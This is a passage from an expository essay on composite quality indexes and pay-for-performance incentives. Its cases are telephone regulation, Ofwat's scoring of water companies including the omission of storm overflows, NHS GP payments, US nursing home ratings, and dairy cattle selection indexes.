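In 1992, before most states had price caps, Berg and Lynch proposed that regulators combine their many telephone standards into one weighted index. Florida had 38. One required a company to give 95% of callers a dial tone within three seconds, and another required it to restore service to 95% of customers within 24 hours of a fault report. The company either passed or failed each standard and got no credit for exceeding it. Regulators tended to look at the failures and ignore everything else.

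Berg and Lynch found the weights by asking telecommunications experts to judge hypothetical companies on behalf of consumers, because customers may not understand the technical terms and have never had to choose between monopolies. In pretests with nine experts from Florida's regulatory commission, each percentage point on a given standard made about the same difference to the overall judgement, whether the change was from 80% to 81% or from 99% to 100%. Passing the standard brought little or no extra credit. A weighted sum therefore described the experts' judgements well.

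In Berg and Lynch's worked example, a company that exactly meets all 38 standards scores 6.10, while one that fails 13 of them scores 8.21. The second company does very well on dial tones and completed calls, which carry high weights, but poorly on repairs. It answers only 79% of calls to its repair service on time, against a standard of 90%, and falls slightly short on restoring service within a day and keeping repair appointments.

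This scoring is compensatory, and its weights let a small gain in dial tones offset a large decline in fast repairs. One percentage point on dial tones adds 0.097 to the score, while one point on 24-hour repairs adds 0.018. A company that raises its dial-tone result from 95% to 100% could let the share of faults it fixes within a day fall from 95% to 68% and keep the same score. The experts may have been right that dial tones matter more overall, since every caller needs one. But price caps seem most likely to lower the quality of repairs, so a regulator worried about price caps would need to monitor repairs separately or set a minimum standard for them.

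### Quality in the price formula

A regulator can link such an index to the cap itself. Many caps let prices rise each year by inflation minus a fixed percentage for expected gains in productivity. With a quality adjustment the formula becomes

allowed price rise = inflation − productivity target + quality adjustment.

With inflation of 3% and a productivity target of 2%, a company with satisfactory service could raise its prices by 1%. A company whose poor service brought an adjustment of −0.5 points could raise them by only 0.5%. In *The Quality of Regulation in Regulating Quality*, Noam designed an incentive for telephone service that could form part of such a formula. The analysis of interstate access ended with a similar proposal to adjust the price cap index to penalise companies whose aggregate quality was unacceptable.

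Weisman shows that penalizing a company a share of its revenue for missing a quality benchmark can reduce its investment in quality. The penalty gives the company a reason to invest enough to meet the benchmark. But if it expects to miss anyway, it will lose part of any extra revenue that better quality brings in, which gives it less reason to invest.

A company with revenue of £100 million has an 80% chance of missing the benchmark, which would bring a penalty of 10% of revenue. Spending £1 million on better service would add £1.05 million to revenue and lower the chance of a miss to 79.9%. Leaving aside other costs, the investment would be profitable if there were no penalty. With the penalty, expected revenue would rise by only £0.98 million, from £92 million to £92.98 million, so the company would not invest. If it started with a 20% chance of missing the benchmark and the same spending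 lowered that to 15%, expected revenue would rise by £1.53 million and the investment would be profitable. The penalty works best on companies already close to the benchmark and may discourage those with the worst service from investing.

Weisman finds that a quality adjustment in the cap formula has similar properties. In his model, taking a share of profit instead of revenue always strengthens the incentive to invest in quality, but it weakens the incentive to cut costs, and creating that incentive is the main purpose of a cap. He prefers publishing whether companies meet their benchmarks. This affects revenue through customers' choices without weakening the incentive to cut costs, though it presumably has less effect where customers can't switch companies. His practical evidence is limited but suggestive. Idaho and Oregon tried sharing telephone companies' revenue with customers and abandoned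 it after problems with service quality.

An index built on Florida's 38 service standards would still have gaps. Sixteen of the standards concerned public telephones, but none covered static on the line, the number of faults or the accuracy of bills. Yet 1,627 of the 3,959 telephone complaints that Florida's regulator logged in 1988, or 41%, were about billing. The regulator's staff checked billing accuracy separately, but a company could have sent out wrong bills without losing a point on the index. Statewide percentages can also hide a town where service is consistently bad, a problem that Berg and Lynch left unresolved.

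## A composite score in the water prices of England and Wales

In 1999, seven years after Berg and Lynch proposed a weighted index of telephone service, Ofwat began to score water companies in a similar way. Ofwat limits what water companies in England and Wales may charge, and it used the score, called the Overall Performance Assessment (OPA), to adjust those limits. The OPA was meant to offset the incentive that price caps give companies to let service decline. The Competition Commission explained this purpose in appendices published with Ofwat's *Notice of Reference* (2010), which concerned a dispute over Bristol Water's prices.

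### Fifteen measures

Ofwat's *Linking service levels to prices* (2002) describes the OPA in its revised form. Companies that supply water and also treat sewage had 15 measures, and companies that only supply water had fewer. Ofwat turned each result into points with the formula

points = 5 + 45 × (result − worst) / (best − worst),

where "worst" and "best" are the ends of a fixed range, which for most measures came from companies' performance in the late 1990s. Bournemouth and West Hampshire Water, for example, scored 99.86 on an index of drinking water quality that had a range of 98.4 to 100. It was 91% of the way up the range and got 46 points. A company outside the range got either 5 or 50.

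Ofwat multiplied the points by weights and added the results. The table shows the weights for a company with both services and the points of an imaginary company whose drinking water is as good as Bournemouth's.

| Measure | Weight | Points | Weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of low water pressure | 0.75 | 44 | 33 |
| Unplanned interruptions to supply | 0.75 | 40 | 30 |
| Hosepipe bans | 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
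| Drinking water quality | 1 | 46 | 46 |
| Sewage flooding indoors, overloaded sewers | 0.5 | 40 | 20 |
| Sewage flooding indoors, other causes | 0.75 | 28 | 21 |
| Properties at risk of sewage flooding | 0.25 | 40 | 10 |
| Bills, complaints and telephone calls | 0.75 | 44 | 33 |
| Other customer service | 0.75 | 40 | 30 |
| Serious pollution incidents, sewage | 0.5 | 30 | 15 |
| Less serious pollution incidents, sewage | 0.25 | 28 | 7 |
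| Sludge disposal | 0.25 | 48 | 12 |
| Sewage treatment works meeting their permits | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Serious pollution incidents, water supply | 0.25 | 44 | 11 |
| Leakage | 0.5 | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 8.75 | | 318 |

The highest possible total is 437.5. The imaginary company gets 73% of that despite the lowest possible mark for its treatment works, because the OPA was compensatory.

Ofwat checked the OPA's weights against a survey in which customers divided 100 points between four areas. Customers gave 28 points to preventing sewage flooding in homes, which had only 17% of the weight. They gave 22 points to environmental performance, which had 31%. So the OPA did not undervalue the environment as a whole, at least by customers' standards.

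### From points to bills

Every five years Ofwat set a price limit for each company, which allowed average charges to rise by inflation plus a percentage called K. The OPA could raise K by up to 0.5 percentage points or lower it by up to 1.0. This single adjustment affected prices for the whole five years. Ofwat made the penalty larger than the reward because customers were generally content with their service and might not want to pay for more, and because companies still had a reason to cut costs at customers' expense.

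Ofwat did not use a formula to convert points into K, saying that no precise rule would give sensible results in all circumstances. In 1999 it had not imposed the maximum penalty because the companies' performance was too similar. A simple rule can still show roughly how much money was at stake. Suppose companies' totals run from 300 to 400, and Ofwat spreads its adjustments evenly between −1.0% and +0.5%. The imaginary company's 318 points then lower its prices by 0.73%. If its revenue is £566.8 million, which Ofwat (2007) gives as Southern Water's regulated turnover for 2006-07, it loses about £4.1 million a year, or £21 million over five years. Bringing all its treatment works up to standard would add 45 points and recover £3.8 million a year.

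The fixed ranges removed some of these incentives. A company got the minimum 5 points for its treatment works if the works that broke their permits served 4.93% or more of its population. In 2002-03 the worst company's figure was 18.83%, according to Ofwat's *Updating the overall performance assessment (OPA)* (2003). That company could have cut it to 5% without gaining a point.

Supply interruptions counted only if they lasted more than six hours, and those longer than 24 hours counted four times as much as those just over six. Ofwat proposed counting interruptions of three to six hours too, but dropped the idea after companies and the Drinking Water Inspectorate warned that rushed repairs might put water quality at risk. The risk they described is the kind of effort substitution found in the two-task model, although drinking water quality was also in the score and had a higher weight.

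Companies' performance in some years had no effect on prices. The prices set in 1999 reflected performance from 1996-97 to 1998-99, and for the next review Ofwat decided to use only 2002-03 and 2003-04. It had planned to include 2001-02 at a lower weight, but companies objected to applying the new method to a year that was nearly over.

### How storm overflows dropped out

When heavy rain overloads the sewers, a storm overflow releases untreated sewage into a river or the sea to keep it from flooding buildings. Ofwat describes its 2024 price review as the first to include river water quality, storm overflows and biodiversity among the environmental measures. However, the original OPA included a measure of unsatisfactory storm overflows, with a weight of 0.25 out of 8.5, which Ofwat removed in 2002.

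Ofwat's first reason was that the measure assessed whether a company's equipment was fit for purpose rather than how the company ran it. The second was that companies' price limits included different improvement programmes, and some companies had inherited environmental problems that the government had decided to deal with over a longer period. A low mark could therefore reflect an agreed schedule rather than bad management.

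Ofwat replaced the old measure with a count of less serious pollution incidents, including those at storm overflows. It also doubled the weight of serious incidents, which it already counted. But it excluded less serious incidents caused by discharges that complied with their permits, as companies had asked. An overflow could therefore spill often without affecting the score if its spills complied with its permit or nobody recorded an incident. The OPA still covered some of the damage from overflows, but not how often or how long they spilled.

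Ofwat left out other things for lack of reliable data. The Environment Agency, which regulates pollution in England, wanted the score to include whether treatment works kept to the flow limits in their permits. Ofwat agreed in principle but did not expect to add this before 2006-07. It also left out about 2,000 small treatment works because the Agency did not yet inspect them consistently. The measure therefore covered 68% of treatment works, which handled about 99.5% of the sewage load. Ofwat would not be able to add sewage flooding of gardens and other outdoor areas until at least 2009-10. It had no measure of biodiversity, and said in 2002 that it could not cover every aspect of performance without making the score too complex.

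Little was known about spills at the time. According to the government, only about 7% of storm overflows in England had monitors in 2010. Companies have since met a target to fit a monitor to every overflow, according to the National Audit Office's *Regulating for investment and outcomes in the water sector* (2025).

A second composite score had much the same gap. Since 2011 the Environment Agency has given water companies in England an annual star rating for environmental performance. The ratings for the early 2020s counted pollution incidents and compliance with discharge permits, among other things. They did not count the number or length of storm overflow spills, so a company could have the top rating and still discharge a lot of untreated sewage.

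### Separate payments

Ofwat replaced the OPA after 2010 with a narrower score for customer service. In its 2014 price review it introduced payments for individual measures, and each company agreed a set of performance commitments. According to Ofwat's *Sector overview final determinations of in-period outcome delivery incentives for 2022-23*, every commitment has either a financial or a reputational incentive. The results for 2022-23 affected bills in 2024-25, so a company no longer waited up to five years for its reward or penalty.

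Separate payments make it easier to see what a company did well or badly, but they are still compensatory. The payment rates work as weights, and in the customer's bill a reward for fewer leaks can cancel a penalty for pollution. A company still earns nothing for an attribute that no commitment covers.

The payments also had mixed results. The National Audit Office found that in the first four years of the 2020–25 price period, the median company improved on six of 12 key measures and got worse on the other six. The companies that had the most trouble with supply interruptions in 2019–20 cut the time their customers spent without water by 26% over four years, but still paid £129 million in penalties for missing their targets. This resembles Weisman's worry about telephone companies, since penalties take money from the companies that probably need to spend the most on improvements.

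For 2025–30, Ofwat says that 12 of the 16 companies would earn net rewards merely by meeting their own forecasts. Whether those rewards reflect better service will depend on how ambitious the forecasts were.

### False reports

Some companies lied about attributes that Ofwat did count. In 2007 Ofwat proposed to fine Southern Water £20.3 million, nearly all of it for deliberately misreporting customer service. The false figures concerned response times for billing inquiries and complaints, according to News Sniffer's *Southern Water accepts £20m fine*. They allowed Southern to raise its prices by more than it should have after both the 1999 and 2004 reviews, presumably through the OPA, which included both response times. WaterWorld's *Ofwat proposes £35.8M fine on Severn Trent Water* reports that Ofwat also proposed to fine Severn Trent Water £35.8 million, £34.7 million of it for deliberately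 misreporting customer service data.

Outside consultants audited the companies' annual returns, but Southern uncovered its own misreporting and told Ofwat and the Serious Fraud Office. The law at the time limited the fine to a single year's misreporting, although the problems began before 2000. Southern separately lowered its prices to return the extra money to customers.

These cases make the OPA's results harder to interpret. In 2002-03 every company with both services reported answering at least 98% of billing inquiries within five working days and 99% of written complaints within ten. The 2004 price review used data from that year, so Southern's figures were probably among the false ones. False reporting may partly explain why companies seemed to respond to what the score rewarded.

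Ofwat found that Southern had also manipulated the sampling of wastewater at some treatment works, which hid poor performance and allowed it to avoid penalties. The company had to restate its data for 2010 to 2017 and pay back £91.2 million for penalties and the delay in imposing them (Ofwat, 2019). It agreed to return another £31.7 million to customers in place of a larger fine.

The company's failures also led to equipment breakdowns and spills that its permits did not allow. Ofwat had performance penalties for the treatment works whose samples Southern manipulated, so these spills did not result from an omission. Adding a measure of storm overflows would not have stopped the company from falsifying its treatment works data.

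### Whether the omission caused the spills

If the OPA led companies to neglect storm overflows, spills should have increased after 2002, when Ofwat dropped the overflow measure. Nobody can check this properly, because so few overflows had monitors. Later totals can mislead, since they rise as companies install monitors. Suppose there are 10,000 overflows and each spills 30 times a year. If companies go from monitoring a tenth of them to monitoring them all, recorded spills rise from 30,000 to 300,000, even though the actual number of spills stays the same.

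The omission is also unlikely to have had a large effect because the sums involved are small. If the overflow measure had a weight of 0.25, moving from the worst mark to the best would have added about 11 points to a company's score. Under the simple rule used earlier, that would be worth just under £1 million a year to a company of Southern's size, or £4.8 million over five years. Companies plan to spend £47 billion on improvements of all kinds between 2025 and 2030. The overflow measure might have encouraged better maintenance if Ofwat had kept it, but it would hardly have paid for rebuilding sewers.

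Attributes with incentives did not reliably improve either. The share of properties at risk of low pressure fell substantially in the OPA's early years. But permit failures grew in the company with the worst treatment works, though Ofwat had also added new conditions to that measure. More recently, the National Audit Office found no significant improvement since 2015-16 in burst mains, supply interruptions or pollution incidents. Omission can't explain poor results on measures for which Ofwat rewarded and penalised companies.

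Limits on spending are a plausible alternative explanation. Ofwat decides how much companies can recover from customers, and a company that considers this too little can ask the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) for a new decision, as the CMA's *PR24 Final determinations summary* explains. Five companies did so after the 2024 review. Ofwat responded to their complaints about pipe renewal in *PR24 redeterminations expenditure allowances* (2025), saying that its allowances assumed the average historical rate of renewal and that it had added money for companies to replace more.

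The record on water mains suggests that money is only part of the explanation. Ofwat allowed companies enough to replace 0.4% of their mains each year between 2020 and 2025. In the first four years they replaced only 0.14% a year, a rate at which replacing the whole network would take 700 years. They still spent 12% more than their total allowances, partly because energy and labour costs rose. The average replacement rate since privatisation was 0.83% a year. The OPA ended years before this slowdown, so it cannot be blamed for it. Water mains don't carry sewage, but the figures show that companies can postpone work on old pipes even when their price limits include money for it.

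The OPA was only one part of regulation. Ofwat also required companies to keep their pipes and equipment in stable condition, and the Environment Agency set permits for discharges. A permit is a minimum standard, so with effective enforcement an illegal spill would be costly whatever the company's score. By January 2025 Ofwat and the Agency were investigating every wastewater company. Weak enforcement therefore seems a better explanation for illegal spills than a measure missing from the score. The missing measure is a more plausible explanation for spills that the permits allowed, because neither the permits nor the score gave companies much reason to reduce them.

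Oversight of ageing sewers was weaker than that of drinking water. The Drinking Water Inspectorate has a duty to inspect drinking water assets, but no regulator has a comparable duty for wastewater. Britain's drinking water is among the best in the world. That could be due to the inspections, but drinking water quality also had one of the two highest weights in the OPA, so the comparison does not separate the effects of inspection and the score.

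Data on spills will be much better after 2025 because every overflow now has a monitor, but they will not isolate the effect of the new measure of storm overflows, which began along with what Ofwat's *Final determinations* calls a quadrupling of new investment. If spills fall, either the incentive or the investment could be responsible. In July 2025 the Independent Water Commission, led by Sir Jon Cunliffe, also recommended replacing Ofwat with a single water regulator for England, and the government agreed to abolish Ofwat. Companies may therefore respond to the new measure under a regulator that enforces permits differently and knows more about the condition of their sewers.

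## Payment and public ratings in health care

Health care researchers have better data on uncounted work than anyone had on storm overflows during Ofwat's OPA. Doctors record much of their work whether or not anyone rewards it, and inspectors of American nursing homes check far more than the government publishes. Several studies have therefore tracked both counted and uncounted care in the same places over the same years.

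### Points for family doctors

In April 2004 the NHS began paying family doctors (GPs) under the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF). British GPs typically work in small, doctor-owned practices that hold contracts with the NHS. The first version of the QOF had more than 150 indicators and provided 20–25% of a practice's income, which made it one of the largest schemes of its kind in the world.

*Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* (Fleetcroft, Steel and colleagues, 2012) describes how the NHS paid general practices for care using a points system. Each indicator carried a number of points, and in the first year a point was worth £75 to an average practice, with three full-time doctors and 6,411 patients. Vaccinating diabetic patients against flu, for example, could earn three points, or £225. A practice earned nothing for the first 25% of these patients it vaccinated,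 £3.75 for each further percentage point up to 85%, and nothing more above that. Doctors could remove patients from the calculation if they judged a treatment unsuitable. Practices earned an average of 96% of the available points, and the incomes of the GPs who owned them rose by around a quarter.

The points acted as weights, and Fleetcroft and colleagues checked whether those weights matched how much each kind of care benefits patients. They found published estimates of health gain for 28 indicators, which accounted for 41% of the clinical payments. In 2004, giving beta blockers to half of the patients with heart disease earned an average practice £525 and would save an estimated 1.1 lives a year. Controlling cholesterol in 60% of these patients earned it £1,200 and would save an estimated 0.5 lives a year.

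Across the indicators, the correlation between the payment for a one-point improvement and the lives it would save was 0.22 in 2004 and −0.03 after the NHS revised the scheme in 2006, and neither figure differs significantly from zero. The correlations with a broader measure of length and quality of life were higher (0.43 and 0.37). They rest on only nine and twelve indicators, which is too few to rule out a moderate relationship. A payment also has to cover the cost of the work, so a cheap treatment that saves many lives may not need a large payment. Still, a practice that was short of time had little financial reason to start with the care that did the most good.

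### Rewarded and unrewarded care after 2004

Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies of the QOF in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*. Eleven had enough data to compare each indicator with a forecast from its earlier trend. Suppose 60% of asthma patients were getting an annual review before the scheme and the share had been rising by 4 points a year. The forecast for three years later is 72%. If practices actually reach 73%, the estimated effect is 1 point, although the share has risen by 13.

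The table gives the median difference from the forecast in percentage points. Simple processes are things a doctor can do at any appointment, such as measuring blood pressure. Complex processes, such as screening diabetic patients for eye disease, usually need a separate arrangement. An intermediate outcome is a result such as controlled blood pressure.

| | Reward introduced, 1 year | Reward introduced, 3 years | Never rewarded, 3 years | Reward withdrawn, 3 years |
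|---|---|---|---|---|
| All indicators | +6.1 | +0.7 | −1.9 | −12.8 |
| Simple processes | +5.8 | +0.6 | −4.3 | −18.0 |
| Complex processes | +24.3 | +10.1 | no data | −46.1 |
| Intermediate outcomes | +2.6 | −0.7 | no data | −12.7 |
| Treatments and vaccinations | +3.8 | +3.2 | −0.2 | −2.8 |

After one year, 74 of 83 rewarded indicators were above their forecasts, but after three years only 40 of 72 were. This is partly because many practices were already doing well in 2004 and had little room to improve. The effect was largest where care had been poorest, with a correlation of −0.77 between the starting level and the gain after one year. Ho and colleagues left some indicators out of the three-year figures because their forecasts exceeded 100%.

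Care that the QOF never rewarded matched its forecast after one year and was 1.9 points below it after three. The middle half of these indicators ranged from 5.5 points below to 0.1 above. One would expect this pattern if practices gradually shifted effort to the care that was rewarded, but the evidence is limited to 19 indicators from a single study (Doran et al., 2011).

The decline in unrewarded care relative to its forecast could also reflect a general slowdown in improvement rather than neglect. Rewarded care also lost about 5 points relative to its forecast between the first and third years. National guidelines and other programmes had been improving British general practice before 2004. If that improvement was going to slow anyway, a straight-line forecast would be too high for both kinds of care, and the estimates would understate the benefit of the payments and overstate the neglect.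 The QOF began across the whole NHS at once, so there was no region without it to use as a comparison.

Among the types of care that the QOF did not reward, nine simple processes fell 4.3 points below forecast, while ten treatments hardly moved. Simple processes take up time in an appointment that doctors could spend on work the QOF pays for, whereas many treatments continue on repeat prescriptions and need little of that time. However, doctors may also have kept doing some processes, such as weighing patients, but stopped recording the results.

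Other studies in the review found that practices paid by the QOF for an activity in one group of patients sometimes did more of it for groups that earned them nothing. This happened with recording risk factors and giving advice on quitting smoking. These halo effects, as the reviewers call them, are examples of complementarity, since a doctor who gets used to asking one patient about smoking will probably ask the next.

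### Records and care

Nearly all of these figures come from records that practices kept themselves, often knowing that the records would determine their pay. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that the blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were at the payment target and systematically lower than readings from other times of the year. Doctors may have measured again until they got an acceptable number, which would be exploitation, or rounded down, which would be falsification.

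Better recording could also raise a practice's score without any change in patients' health, because the QOF counted a missing reading as a failure. Suppose a practice has 100 patients with high blood pressure, measures 50 of them and finds 35 under control. Its score is 35%. If nobody's blood pressure changes but the practice measures 80 patients the next year and again finds 70% of them under control, its score rises to 56%.

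Evidence from outside the practices is therefore valuable. Fichera, Gray and Sutton (2016), in *How do individuals’ health behaviours respond to an increase in the supply*, used a household survey in which people with conditions covered by the QOF reported their own habits. They looked for a sudden change when the scheme began and found that these people smoked 0.7 fewer cigarettes a day, or 18% of the average. Weight and daily drinking, which the scheme did not pay doctors to reduce, did not change significantly. The QOF did pay for advice on giving up smoking, so the fall in smoking was not simply an unrewarded benefit. Yet patients did not report significantly more of that advice, so it is unclear how the scheme might have reduced smoking.

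The evidence on hospital admissions is also favourable. By the third year, admissions that good primary care can prevent had fallen by 7.7% for conditions in the QOF relative to preventable admissions for other conditions. But the government introduced other policies in the same period, and deaths from QOF conditions did not fall faster than expected from trends in other countries.

Patients in one study reported slightly worse continuity of care after 2004, meaning more trouble seeing the same doctor each time. In interviews, many practice staff said that the indicators drew attention away from unrewarded care and from whatever the patient had come to discuss. The 19 unrewarded indicators could not have detected this because, much like the rewarded ones, they cover clinical tasks that a doctor can enter in a computer, and little of a doctor's listening is recorded there.

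### When the payment stops

The NHS removed many indicators from the QOF in 2014. Two years later Scotland ended all QOF payments, while England kept them. In both cases, researchers could track the same work before and after it stopped counting towards pay.

Recorded quality fell quickly after the payments stopped. Across 31 indicators, the median was 10.7 points below the expected level after one year and 12.8 points below after three. These estimates need weaker assumptions than estimates of the effect of introducing the scheme, because recorded quality had been steady until then.

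The drop and the original gain were measured on different sets of indicators, so the gap between them may be smaller than it looks. Ho and colleagues also compared 14 groups of identical or similar indicators for which they had figures on both the introduction and the withdrawal of a reward. Introducing the reward had raised these by 3.8 points after one year and 1.4 after three. Withdrawing it lowered them by 3.9 points after one year and again by 3.9 after three, relative to the level before withdrawal. The loss was therefore about as large as the first year's gain and larger than the gain that remained after three years.

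Some of the decline was probably only in what doctors recorded. For example, the NHS stopped paying doctors for advising women with epilepsy about pregnancy. Doctors had not routinely recorded this advice before the QOF, and may have gone back to giving it without recording it. Doctors normally record prescriptions, by contrast, because patients need them to get their medicine. Treatments fell by only 2.8 points, which suggests that care declined less than the overall figures imply. But treatments are easier to continue than yearly foot examinations, so the small drop may not be a good guide to other care.

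Effort substitution could explain the losses after 2014, when practices still earned money from the remaining indicators. It is a poor explanation for Scotland, where recorded quality also fell after payment had ended for all QOF indicators. Scottish practices may have dropped work that no longer earned money, or stopped documenting it. Ho and colleagues suggest that years of payment may also have weakened doctors' own motivation to keep standards up. This effect cannot occur in the two-task model from the economic literature, where the agent's satisfaction from good work is fixed.

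In randomised trials in the United States and Australia, improvements also faded when payments ended. The American researchers had paid for better care of high blood pressure, and the Australian researchers for chlamydia testing. An organisation that drops a measure to simplify its score should therefore expect the recorded result for that measure to get worse, even if people have met the standard for years.

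### Published measures in American nursing homes

A public rating can affect a provider's income even if no bonus depends on it, because families may choose a different provider. In 2002 the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes in the United States, began publishing quality measures for every nursing home, first in six states in April and then nationwide in November. The measures included the share of residents confined to bed and the share who needed help with daily activities.

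Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that nursing homes' scores improved on the published dimensions and deteriorated on the unpublished ones. Demand also became sensitive to the published scores, which gave homes a reason to improve them. She found no evidence that homes had cut staff or other resources related to quality, so they seem to have redirected existing resources, a simple form of effort substitution.

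Lu's companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, shows which unpublished aspects of quality suffered. State inspectors visit each home about once a year, check roughly 190 requirements, far more than the ten or so published measures, and issue a citation for each one the home fails. Lu used inspections of 5,434 homes between January and September 2002 to compare how inspection results changed after April in the six pilot states with how they changed elsewhere.

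In the pilot states, the share of residents with bladder or bowel problems fell by about 1 percentage point, from an average of 4.6%. The share confined to bed also fell. Other published measures, such as help with daily activities, did not change significantly, perhaps because even excellent nursing can do little for someone who can no longer move. Total citations rose by 1.2 per inspection. The increase came from citations for quality of life and administration, which the published measures barely covered. Citations for unpublished aspects of nursing care stayed about the same.

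Lu's tentative explanation is that the published measures mostly covered nursing care, so work to improve them also helped with related unpublished tasks, which roughly offset the time it took from them. Quality of life and administration had less in common with the published measures, so they lost staff time without a similar benefit.

Inspectors in the pilot states might have become stricter when the policy drew attention to nursing homes, which would have increased citations even if care stayed the same. But stricter inspectors would presumably also have issued more citations for nursing care. More seriously, the data end within six months of the change, so they cannot show whether the neglect lasted. Lu also warns that homes may have done the right thing if the published measures mattered most for residents' health.

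Lu found that nonprofit homes responded to publication in the same way as commercial ones, although they had fewer citations overall. Nonprofits that depended more on donations were more likely to do worse on the unpublished dimensions. Her explanation is that nonprofits aim to serve more residents, so they put their effort into the qualities that attract them.

Another evaluation of the policy, which looked at patients recovering after a hospital stay, was more favourable. Aspects of care not covered by the published measures improved overall, mainly in homes that scored well or improved a lot on those measures. In low-scoring homes they stayed the same or got worse. A well-run home may improve its management in ways that help all its patients, while a struggling one may be able to raise a score only by taking staff from other work. If so, an average across all homes would hide neglect in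 the struggling homes, where it does residents the most harm.

Nursing homes assess their own residents for the published measures, so a home can improve its score by recording fewer problems. Some of the improvement Lu found may therefore be underreporting. Her evidence of decline is harder for the homes to manipulate because it comes from citations, which outside inspectors issue.

Managers do not always act on a rating. *Health Care Providers and the Public Reporting of Nursing Home Quality* describes a 2004 survey to which 724 of 1,502 nursing home administrators responded. Four fifths of those who replied had looked at their first published results, but what they did next depended on whether they believed the scores were valid.

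### The days between inspections

In 2008 the government added a composite rating of one to five stars. It consists mainly of inspection results, with adjustments for very high or very low staffing and quality measures. A home with one star for its inspections can have at most two stars overall, so its other scores can only partly offset poor inspections. In *Written Testimony of Susan Feng Lu* (2023), prepared for a Senate committee, Lu cites research in which one-star homes lost market share after the rating began and five-star homes gained it.

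An inspection lasts a few days, so the rating leaves out most of the year. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) uses daily payroll records from nearly every American nursing home to study what happens around inspections. On the day of the strongest response, a home's nurses together worked 10.2 hours more than usual and its nursing assistants 6.6 hours more. Admissions fell by 9% and temporary discharges, in which a patient leaves and returns within two weeks, rose by 4%, leaving more staff for each remaining resident.

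The extra hours disappeared the day after the inspection, and some staff worked slightly less than usual. Inspections are officially unannounced, though homes reportedly sometimes know when to expect one. Chen and Dillender could not tell how much of the response began before the inspection, because the recorded start dates are unreliable.

The ratings still contain useful information. Chen and Dillender studied 5.6 million Medicare cases and used how far patients lived from better- and worse-rated nursing homes to separate a nursing home's effect from the kind of patient it attracts. Staying in a home with an above-median inspection rating lowered the risk of death within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, from an average of about 15%. If every home temporarily improves by a similar amount for inspections, the ranking stays the same even though all the results are too good. The ratings predicted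 survival better among homes whose staffing changed less during inspections, but they accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in homes' effects on mortality.

A family choosing between two homes can use their rank, but a regulator enforcing a minimum standard needs to know the level of care in each. A home that meets the standard only with extra nurses on duty may fail its residents for the rest of the year.

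Chen and Dillender also followed homes after inspectors had cited them for one of 14 kinds of failure. Some citations led to lasting improvements in the quality concerned, but those with vaguer criteria and smaller fines had little effect. They found little evidence that a citation improved or worsened other qualities, so pressure to improve one quality does not necessarily harm the others.

### A Californian scheme with little effect

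In *Can you get what you pay for?*, Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal (2010) tested the two-task model on groups of doctors in California. PacifiCare, a large health insurer, announced in 2002 that it would pay a bonus to groups that reached a target on any of five clinical measures. The target was the level that the best quarter of groups had reached the year before. A year later PacifiCare joined other insurers in a larger scheme with six measures, five of them the same.

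PacifiCare had already been publishing quality data in both California and the Pacific Northwest, but it paid no such bonuses in the Northwest. Mullen and colleagues could therefore separate the effect of payment from that of publication, which few earlier studies could do. They also had data on measures that carried no reward.

Some of the rewarded measures improved, and the effect was greater where the expected reward was larger. But the researchers found neither a major improvement in quality nor "notable disruption in care". An earlier study of the PacifiCare bonuses had found a significant improvement in only one of three measures, cervical cancer screening, which rose by about 3 percentage points.

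The bonuses were modest. A group of average size could earn at most $29,667 a year for all its doctors from PacifiCare's original clinical targets. British practices, which are typically much smaller, earned an average of $133,200 from the QOF. Groups far below or far above the target also had almost no incentive to improve. The lack of harm is reassuring about schemes of this kind, but it is weak evidence about what a strong incentive would do.

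Paying for quality had uneven results in nursing homes as well. Some states added quality bonuses to their Medicaid payments, and evaluators compared their nursing homes with those in other states. In the states with bonuses, fewer residents were physically restrained or in serious pain, and fewer developed pressure sores. Staffing and some other rewarded measures did not change, and others got worse.

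### Reward size, shared work and the number of indicators

The size of the reward helps explain the Californian result but not the whole pattern. Up to a quarter of a practice's income depended on the QOF, but the scheme caused at most a small decline in the unrewarded care that researchers measured. The American government paid nursing homes nothing for their published scores in 2002, yet Lu found clear signs of neglect within months. A home with poor scores could lose residents, and an empty bed may cost it more than a small bonus would bring in.

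Whether the rewarded and unrewarded tasks share the same work seems more important. Mullen and colleagues give the example of a computer system that reminds patients about appointments. A medical group that installs one to raise its breast cancer screening rate can also use it for diabetic blood tests, so both improve even if only one earns money. But a nursing assistant who spends an extra half hour helping a resident to walk cannot spend that time organising activities for the others.

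The best evidence on this point comes from comparisons within a single scheme, where the reward and the organisations are the same. In Lu's nursing homes, unpublished nursing care held steady while quality of life got worse. In British practices, simple tasks at appointments declined, but unrewarded treatments did not. Both comparisons fit the idea that neglect depends on whether the work competes for the same time. However, neither study assigned tasks to groups at random.

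The number of indicators distinguishes the cases less clearly. The Californian schemes and the nursing home reports both used a handful of measures, with different results. A long list such as the QOF's covers more clinical care but takes up more of each appointment. Ho and colleagues cite a study of diabetic patients in which control of blood pressure and cholesterol improved after 2004 while control of blood sugar got worse, although the QOF rewarded all three. Sherry's model of doctors' services predicts declines like this one and those in the Medicaid results. The decline in blood sugar control could have other causes, since diabetes tends to progress and blood sugar may be harder to control.

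## Breeding dairy cattle by an economic index

In dairy breeding, uncounted qualities can get worse even when nobody moves time and attention away from them, as people can in schools, factories and hospitals. Breeders use an index of traits to choose the parents of the next generation, and a trait outside the index also changes if it is genetically linked to the traits inside it. The fertility of American Holsteins, the main dairy breed in the United States, declined in this way for decades and then began to improve.

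### How a selection index works

A selection index is a composite score for animals. For each trait, geneticists estimate how far a bull's daughters will differ from the average because of the genes he passes on. They multiply each estimate by the trait's economic value and add the results. The main American index, Net Merit, comes from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and predicts the extra lifetime profit from a bull's average daughter. *Net merit as a measure of lifetime profit* (USDA, 2025) defines a trait's economic value as the profit from one more unit of it when the other traits in the index stay the same.

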